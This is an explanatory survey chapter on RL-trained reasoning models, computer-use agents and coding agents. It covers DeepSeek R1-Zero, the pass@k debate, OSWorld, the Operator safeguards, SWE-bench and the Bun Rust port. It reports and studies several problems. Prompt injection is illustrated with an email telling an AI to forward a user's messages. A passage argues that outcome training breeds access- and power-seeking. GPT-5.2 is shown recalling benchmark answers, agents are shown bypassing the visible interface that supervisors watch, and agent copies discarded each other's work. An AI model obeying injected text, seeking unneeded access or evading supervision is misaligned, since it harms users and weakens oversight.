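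### How DeepSeek trained a model on its own attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its cleanest experiment was a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, and went straight to reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Each round had four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning followed by a final result.
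2. **Check.** A program compares the result with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Correct answers earn a reward. Putting the reasoning in the required format earns one too.
3. **Compare.** The training program measures each reward *r* against the other answers in the group: *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct, and we count only correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
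4. **Update.** The program adjusts the model's weights to make the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, with 32 questions each time, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers. InstructGPT's reward came from a network that predicted what people would like, whereas R1-Zero received no reward for an answer that was pleasant but wrong.

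On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, the model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

This is good evidence for Branwen. R1-Zero learned from the results of what it wrote, and its score rose by 62 points even though it could only output text. A gain that large from the same pretrained model also counts against the strongest form of Barak's view, in which reinforcement learning mostly adapts a pretrained model to a particular use.

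But the improvement made the model harder to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one line of reasoning. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Karnofsky wanted a tool that was both capable and transparent, but DeepSeek had to give up a little capability to make R1 more transparent.

### One attempt or hundreds

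A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably finds solutions it used to find occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

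pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at A but worse at B:

| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

With one attempt, the trained model is more than four times as good. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves A but nearly always fails B.

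Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained ones overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The untrained models also gave high probability to the trained models' answers, which suggests that the training had selected solutions they could already produce. Lucky guesses don't explain much of the untrained models' success, since the researchers found at least one answer with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that an untrained model solved.

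Someone who asks a question usually wants one good answer. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 answers is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. Programmers can sometimes find the correct answer by running tests, but a traveller has no similar way to choose among 256 itineraries. So the result of Yue and colleagues does not refute Branwen's claim about better answers, though it favours Barak's view of where the ability came from.

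### Can training add ability that was not there?

The update rule explains why reinforcement learning might struggle to teach anything new. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem. A group of 16 attempts fails completely about 7% of the time when the success rate is 15.6%, but about 98% of the time when it is 0.1%, so the model learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

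In their own experiments on five models, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They then had a teacher write out reasoning for about 20 problems near the limit of each model's ability, trained the model on these, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than before any training. This extended what the models could do, but it needed the teacher's solutions to get started, so the models did not teach themselves by acting.

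Training for longer may help too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula in which training changes a token's score in proportion to how often the model already chooses it. Early training therefore strengthens familiar successes and can squeeze out rare, better options. Once the familiar choices are nearly certain, their growth slows, and a better option that the model happens to try can start to catch up. If this is right, Yue and colleagues measured the early phase. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the model continuing to try the rare option.

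The most careful test of the two views used models small enough for the researchers to control everything they learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models on made-up arithmetic problems of two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries, did not improve. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 on harder problems by as much as 42%. Training on much harder problems didn't produce these gains.

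Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the models had seen of one kind of story problem. Reinforcement learning could carry skills over to it when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. These were tiny models on artificial problems, so the thresholds won't transfer to commercial systems. But the experiment shows how both sides could have reported honest results, depending on how hard their problems were for the model they started with.

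Some of the disagreement is also about statistics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" ability, based on one training run in which pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, shows why such small differences need more support. He re-tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one showed both an early lead and a later loss, and only narrowly. None did after he corrected for running many tests.

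He found that length limits also distorted the comparisons. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one untrained model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so part of the trained model's advantage came from finishing within the limit.

With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, the reversal was real for two small models, while two larger ones showed no clear loss. Yang traced the reversal to 2% to 3% of the problems the untrained model could solve. On these, the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. Before training, the model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other never. Most other hard problems became easier for the model.

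Branwen's 2016 view and Barak's 2023 view are both partly right. As Branwen predicted, reinforcement learning made models much better at answering in a single attempt, which is what people normally want. It did so by rewarding correct answers that the pretrained model could already produce occasionally, which is close to Barak's account of where the intelligence comes from. If DeepSeek had started from a network with random weights, nearly every group of 16 answers would have been entirely wrong, leaving nothing to reward. Branwen allowed for this by warning about learning from scratch.

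### Thinking longer, looking things up and learning from results

R1-Zero improved both because of training and because its answers got longer. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training, so extra computation helps by itself. Partway through training, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy jumped. But training had taught the model to use the extra length, and a model that simply writes more won't necessarily improve.

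R1-Zero gathered no outside information. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on both sides of the pass@k debate comes from mathematics and coding, where the question usually contains everything needed to answer it. Branwen had said acting might add nothing in such cases.

Searching is different, because one result can determine what to look for next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't already know must first find the director's name and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, hundreds of attempts won't help. On questions that needed two separate facts, extra searches stopped helping after the second. Here the gain comes from access to information, which Karnofsky's proposal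 allows a tool to have.

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether training on outcomes adds anything once a model can search. They compared three versions of the same model with seven billion weights. One had no extra training, one was trained to imitate expert searches for 200 questions, and one was trained by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions, with a reward for correct answers. Each version then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that needed one search to build on another. The version with no extra training solved 77 at least once, the version trained by imitation 73, and the version trained by reinforcement learning 81.

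Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of ability, but the evidence is weak. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, and six coin tosses would be at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with imitation, where the split was nine questions to one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. At one attempt, the reinforcement-learning version was about level with the untrained one. Its later advantage came mainly from using what it found better, and what it searched for changed little. This is quite different from Branwen's picture of a system that becomes more intelligent by choosing better data.

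*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for an agent that looks up knowledge. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best result from two attempts beat the original model's best from 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the reversals that Yue and colleagues found at larger numbers of attempts. Still, needing an eighth as many attempts saves a lot of money for anyone paying for each one, whether or not the ability is new.

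### Does training on results make a model care about consequences?

If training on outcomes improves answers, developers will want more of it, but it may also affect safety. The May 2026 LessWrong post *power seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that such training will gradually remove a safety advantage of prediction. The post calls a pretrained model "consequence-blind" because pretraining never rewards it for influencing what comes next. The model therefore has no reason, for example, to gather computing power to improve its own predictions.

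Reinforcement learning rewards a step for what it leads to, as R1-Zero's training did on a small scale. Every token in a correct answer shares the credit, so if the model writes "wait", rechecks a line and reaches the right result, "wait" becomes more likely. In that training, a step's consequences end with the answer, but an agent that works for days could earn its reward partly because it obtained a password or a larger budget on the first morning. According to the post, the tendency to seek such access and resources should grow with the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they require.

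The post doesn't claim that current models seek power outright. Pretraining comes first and seems to shape models more strongly than later training does, and a helpful character rarely interferes with solving a mathematics problem. The post expects developers to exceed this safe margin anyway, because systems that plan for long-term results are useful and a cautious laboratory could lose its lead to a less cautious one.

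The account of pretraining follows from how the training works. The prediction about agents needs a further step, from getting access because a task requires it to seeking power in general. For this step, the post relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as money and access. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of this idea and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. His objection is to the general argument, but it also applies to the post's last step. It does not affect the post's account of training.

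Even if reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do, it could still teach the model to seek more resources and access than it needs. A model cannot earn reward for a strategy it never tries, but it may try this one because pretraining text is full of people acquiring money, allies and access to get things done. If a model asks for more access than it needs in one attempt out of 100, and those attempts succeed more often than the others, the same kind of update that improved R1-Zero's mathematics would make the habit common.

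## Agents that operate a browser or a desktop

AutoGPT and BabyAGI often failed on the web because they had to work from the messy code behind each page. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that worked from screenshots instead and could move the cursor, click and type. Engineers call such a system a computer-use agent. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* presents this as a reversal, with the model adapting to the software people already use instead of developers building special tools for it.

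OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in its own browser. In July 2025 it added the same abilities to ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, which could also read pages as text and run commands. By June 2026 Google had added computer control to one of its general models, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

### From screenshot to click

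If the traveller asks a computer-use agent to book a taxi, it repeats this cycle:

1. **Screenshot.** The scaffold takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model along with the request.
2. **Interpretation.** The model works out what the picture shows, perhaps a booking form with an empty box for the pick-up address.
3. **Action.** The model outputs a command such as "click at 600, 400". The numbers are distances in pixels from the left and top edges.
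4. **Execution.** The scaffold moves the cursor there and clicks.
5. **New screenshot.** A second picture shows whether the box is now ready for typing, and the model chooses its next action.

A computer-use agent, unlike the kitchen robot SayCan, can often detect a failed action from the next screenshot. Anthropic observed Claude correcting itself and trying again.

Clicks have to be exact, so Anthropic trained Claude to count pixels. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the company's service shrinks large images before the model sees them, so the scaffold has to convert the model's coordinates back to the screen's. If a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide is shrunk to 1,280, a button that the model places 600 pixels from the left edge is 900 pixels from the edge on the actual screen, and without the conversion the click will miss it.

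The agent also sees nothing between screenshots. In one later test, a pop-up advertisement drifted across a travel site. The agent located the close button, but by the time it clicked, the button had moved.

### Why screenshots won

At first, agents worked better from text than from pictures. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared screenshots with the accessibility tree, a text list of the items on the screen with their names, positions and sizes. GPT-4 completed 12.24% of the tasks using the tree, while the best model working from screenshots alone completed 5.8%. *Agent S*, a research system from October 2024, still used both.

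Xie and colleagues nevertheless expected screenshots to work better in the long run. Any program with a window can be captured in a screenshot, but some programs supply a poor accessibility tree or none at all. A tree can also run to tens of thousands of tokens, far more than AutoGPT could give GPT-4 at once.

The main change was in training. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly it learned to use others. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator first learned from examples to read screens and click accurately, and then learned through reinforcement learning to reason, correct errors and cope with unexpected events. Reinforcement learning is the kind of learning from results that Branwen expected to matter, though the card doesn't separate its effect from that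 of the examples.

Reading the screen gives agents access to nearly every program, but it is still a poor way to do some jobs. In OpenAI's tests, Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, against 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built from. OpenAI blamed the visual interface. Operator would read a long random string off the screen and retype it with mistakes instead of copying and pasting it. Later agents can switch to code where it works better. On one set of long office tasks in 2026, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the visible interface.

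### Passing the human baseline on short tasks

OSWorld, a test by Xie and colleagues, has 369 tasks on a real desktop running inside a virtual machine. One task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the cookies are gone, so any method that works counts. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those only by recognising that they are impossible. Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes.

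Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld in October 2024, when the next-best model working from screenshots scored 7.7%. The test's maintainers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% on it in March 2026, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop*. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% without using the accessibility tree or code, and the best system of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

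GPT-5.4's score does not show that a machine is now more reliable than an expert at everyday computer work, as Digitalic concluded, because the baseline came from students using unfamiliar software. Digitalic also relays criticisms from the research group Epoch AI, which found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks from the command line and take shortcuts with scripts on another 30%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of only the end result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original test, and agents still made mistakes with clicks. Even so, scores on the original test rose from 15% to over 80% in less than two years, which is far too much for these flaws to explain.

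### Long tasks, and two ways to score them

Performance on two-minute tasks is weak evidence of whether someone can delegate an afternoon's work to an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is simulated by another model.

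The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks at a cost of about $72 each. No agent in the researchers' breakdown by task length completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. The agents could mostly click and write code well enough, but they failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

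The same run also has a partial score of 54.8%, which averages the credit the agent earns across all tasks. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and full completion counts only the tasks where the agent passes every one. Suppose four tasks have 27 equal checkpoints each, and an agent passes all 27 in one task and 20 in each of the others. It has completed 25% of the tasks, but its partial score is 87/108, or 81%. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can finish a job unaided needs the full completion rate, since an expense claim with one wrong account code may be rejected.

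OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score on a later release of the test, and it covers only the tasks that work without the internet. It isn't comparable with the 20.6% scored by the best agent of June, which was measured differently and on different tasks. On the same measure as Astra, OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% and its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7%, so Astra's lead is small.

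Judging by two other agents' results, Astra probably completes around 30% of the tasks, if the offline tasks are much like the rest. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, one run of Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 73.1% and completed 33.3% of the tasks. The benchmark tracker Steel lists an agent called Simular Sai with a partial score of 73.0% and full completion of 28.25%.

The highest full-completion score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is 44.33%, more than double the June record. It also comes from Claude Opus 5, which had a partial score of 77.67% in that run. But the leaderboard has a second entry for the same model at the same effort setting, at 31.43%, with no explanation for the difference. Steel also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. In all three runs, the agents left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

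### What makers kept of the tool arrangement

Operator worked almost exactly as Karnofsky's 2012 proposal would have allowed, searching freely but asking before it paid. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces its standing instructions, which required it to get the user's approval before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message. It was instructed not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding something to a shopping cart.

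OpenAI also required users to type their own passwords and payment details. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. Operator refused to trade shares or make bank transfers, and OpenAI blocked it from some websites.

OpenAI had evidence that Operator needed supervision. It ran the agent without safeguards on 100 requests of the sort it expected from users, and found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could easily have reversed eight. The other five were more serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

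That estimate is probably optimistic, because users may approve a request without reading it. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, but OpenAI's figures don't show how often people clicked "yes" without looking. If users noticed, hypothetically, 70% of the mistakes they were asked to confirm, confirmations would catch only 64% of mistakes overall. In AutoGPT's standard mode, the scaffold stopped at every command, but Operator's model had to recognise which steps were important enough to ask about. If it misunderstood a step, it might also fail to ask.

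Makers have since kept these checks but made some more flexible. OpenAI kept the confirmations and watch mode when it moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025. Google's version for Gemini 3.5 Flash includes user confirmation as an optional safeguard for businesses. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, tells developers to have a person confirm financial transactions and other decisions with real consequences, but leaves them to build the check.

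With Astra, OpenAI went further towards letting the agent continue without the user. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can ask a question and carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If the user never replies, it makes sensible assumptions where it can, but waits for the user on consequential decisions. OpenAI also uses Auto-review, an automatic check that can refuse an action. On a set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Auto-review reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failure score from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%.

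This is close to what Branwen expected, since software has taken over part of the reviewer's job. But at least by default, people still approve the consequential steps, where a check is most worth the time.

Supervised modes may protect users less as agents rely more on code, because a user in watch mode could miss an important step that doesn't appear on the screen. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks.

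### Prompt injection

Suppose the traveller asks an assistant to check an email about a flight, and the email contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the traveller's other messages. Text planted in material an AI reads, to make the AI follow someone else's orders, is called a prompt injection. An agent with the mailbox open could obey by sending the messages, while a chat model that obeyed could only print something strange.

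The risk therefore grows when one system both reads untrusted text and acts. It's hard to remove because the model receives the user's request and the untrusted text in the same input and has to determine which instructions to follow. A computer-use agent is especially exposed because it may read anything on the screen.

Developers knew about this weakness before they released the agents. Anthropic warned of it at launch and argued that it was better to face such problems while models were still weak. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI had delayed Operator over the same concern, and that its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing an agent without proper safeguards. Karnofsky would have wanted OpenAI's delay, but both companies released their agents without having solved the problem.

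OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injections that had fooled earlier versions. It was susceptible to 62% of them with no protection, 47% with a warning in its instructions, and 23% after further training. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning. OpenAI chose cases that were known to work, and most web pages contain no attack, so these percentages don't measure the chance of an attack succeeding on an ordinary day.

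A separate program monitored the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible injection. It caught 99% of 77 test attacks, up from 79% before OpenAI updated it in response to one testing session. The improvement shows that a company can repair such a filter quickly, but also that many attacks of a new kind can get past it first. The filter raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. That rate would hardly matter for a short task, but an agent that views 300 screens in a long task would stop needlessly about once per task.

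Later protections have not fully prevented prompt injection. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Computer use tool* still warned developers that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds on web pages or in images, even when they conflict with the user's instructions, and advised keeping the agent away from sensitive data. OpenAI's low failure scores for Astra come from a benchmark that covers harmful side effects of computer use in general and gives no rate for injections, so they don't show that the problem is solved.

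### Danger from outsiders

OpenAI's card for Operator lists three parties who might cause harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a website that tries to take control of the agent. The 2012 debate covered the first two at length, but its main arguments hardly addressed the case of a well-meaning user whose well-behaved AI follows a stranger's instructions. Branwen came closer when he mentioned that someone might hack a whole fleet of drones, but a hacker has to break into a drone's software, while a prompt injection only has to appear somewhere the agent will read it.

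Karnofsky's tool would also have been exposed, since it would have read whatever its searches returned. But its output would be a report, and a traveller who saw "forward all messages to this address" in a plan for reaching the airport would refuse. This protection works whether or not the AI has goals of its own, which was the main dispute in 2012. It's weaker when the injected text changes the advice instead of adding an order. If a planted review persuades the tool to recommend a fraudulent taxi company, the plan looks like the one the traveller asked for.

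## Coding agents, from SWE-bench to unattended software work

Coding agents read, edit, run and test software. Programmers already do most of their work in text, so these agents had an easier start than computer-use agents, which had to learn to work with screens designed for people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that Claude took inside other companies' software. Almost half were software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

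Software suits agents partly because pretraining text contains a great deal of code. Most serious projects also have a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software still works. Running the tests on a change can take minutes and cost little, and AI developers can use the results as the reward in reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Programmers can also usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, though Claude judged which ones were, and the sample included work outside programming. Restoring old code helps less once people start using the changed software, because it doesn't bring back customer records that a faulty version deleted.

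Companies will also pay for coding agents. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set no limit on its programmers' use of AI. The company's monthly spending on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

### From finishing a line to finishing a job

In 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The programmer decided whether to accept each suggestion and ran the program, so Copilot was a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

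In 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it marketed as an AI software engineer, and researchers at Princeton published SWE-agent. According to *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024), SWE-agent works through an "Agent-Computer Interface", a set of commands designed for a model instead of a person. Such agents could edit a file, run the program, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex brought agents that worked this way to a much larger market in 2025, and by 2026 a single engineer could run dozens at once.

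Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how each generation of coding tools affected the number of commits (saved sets of changes) made by more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Commits rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. If we treat these as running totals, moving from autocomplete to interactive agents raised commits by about 71% (from 1.4 to 2.4 times the original number). Moving on to autonomous agents added only about 17%, so most of the gain came while a person was still working alongside the agent.

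### How SWE-bench scores a repair

*SWE-bench* (2023), the best-known test of coding agents, collected 2,294 problems that people had reported in 12 Python projects on GitHub, together with the changes that fixed them. At first, models failed nearly all of these problems.

Suppose users report that a taxi-booking program crashes whenever an address contains an apostrophe. The model receives this report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. The scoring program runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen: tests that failed on the old code and should pass if the crash is gone, and tests that passed on the old code and should still pass. A model that fixes the crash but breaks the fare calculation scores zero for that problem, because every test must pass.

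In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench problems, or about 45. Some problems were unfair, so OpenAI hired software engineers to check 1,699 of the problems and kept 500, which it released with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). By February 2026 the best score on this smaller set was 80.9%.

That month OpenAI stopped reporting the score. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appeared in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that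 the description didn't include.

An agent that solved all but those 82 problems would score 83.6%, so the record was already close to the highest score an agent could fairly be expected to reach.

Agents could also pass unfair tests by remembering the answers, because the projects and their repairs were public and had entered the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the project's later release notes. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce parts of the original problems or repairs.

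The flawed tests make scores too low and the memorised answers make them too high, so we can't say how much of the last few points was real progress. The 80.9% and 1.96% scores also aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI removed many bad problems in between. These faults are far too small to explain most of the rise, but new work that people used is more convincing evidence than a score on old bug fixes.

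### How one engineer supervised the port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage much of the memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun. Another language, Rust, detects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, and merged the result into Bun's main code after 11 days.

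In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he did the rewrite. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was an employee testing the company's own unreleased model, Claude Fable 5. His account is unusually detailed, but he had an interest in the outcome.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a guide. It also analysed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner read the results. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

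He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which several copies of Claude had different jobs. One copy wrote a change, at least two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found that some new code released memory while another part of the program was still using it. The code had looked plausible, and the Rust compiler had accepted it.

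The first attempt at the full translation went wrong within two minutes. The copies shared files, and one ran a command that set aside all the copies' unsaved work. Another brought some of it back, and a further command discarded changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid these commands, then divided the work among four groups of 16 copies, each with its own set of files.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full translation took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling into a runnable program. After that, the workflows kept repairing the code until it passed Bun's whole test suite on six kinds of computer.

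Sumner still had plenty to do. He decided that the project was worth trying, that Claude should translate everything at once, and that the new code should closely follow the old. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows, read their output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the process that produced the bad code instead of correcting the code by hand. At the end he checked that the tests had really run, tried Bun himself and merged the code.

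He couldn't have approved every line. The final change added more than a million lines, and reading one per second without sleep would have taken about 280 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. This is close to the arrangement Drexler proposed, in which people guide and monitor the work from outside the main loop.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but he said Bun would never have given it a year. So the agents did work that would otherwise not have been done, rather than taking over work people were already doing.

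The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a check that also updated a list of files. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, but Rust removed it from the version for customers, so the list stopped updating there while the developers' version still worked. The new release also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. In July Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which uses Bun, so Anthropic was by then relying on the translation in its own product.

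The conditions for this project were close to ideal. Claude had a working original to copy, and the test suite's checks, about a million of them, were written in a third language, so they could be run on the new version without changes. Few projects begin with such an exact description of what the finished program should do. If a company wants a new booking system but hasn't decided how refunds should work, it can't write a test to check whether the agent got them right. Bun is strong evidence that one person can supervise a very large job when tests can check most of the work, but much weaker evidence about jobs where someone still has to work out what to check.

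### How often people switch off approval

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, during about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between instructions), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop giving permission in advance and start watching for trouble instead. That seems likely, but the difference may also arise because people who were comfortable handing over work from the start are the ones who go on to use the product 750 times.

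This partly supports Branwen's prediction that users would drop approval as they came to trust agents. Even the experienced users still required approval for some actions in more than half of their sessions. The median unattended stretch lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

In other companies' products that use Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, and in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, since a bad compiler can simply sit unused. But while we might expect people to drop approval first where mistakes do little harm, the figures suggest that they also drop it when there are too many steps to approve, whatever harm a mistake could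 do.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions. The figure was about 12 for people who knew the subject well and five for novices, so the users best able to check the work also delegated more of it.

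Both studies rely on Claude to classify what happened, and Anthropic sells the product. The second study left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. Its figures therefore describe how people and Claude divide the work when a person is present, and probably understate how much Claude decides overall.

### When review becomes the slow step

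In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main version.

The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Not all of this increase was due to AI, because other things at the company changed too. When the researchers compared developers who had adopted AI with colleagues in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to the tools. That estimate is also uncertain because the company didn't assign the tools at random.

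The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this mostly by letting AI do the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
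| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

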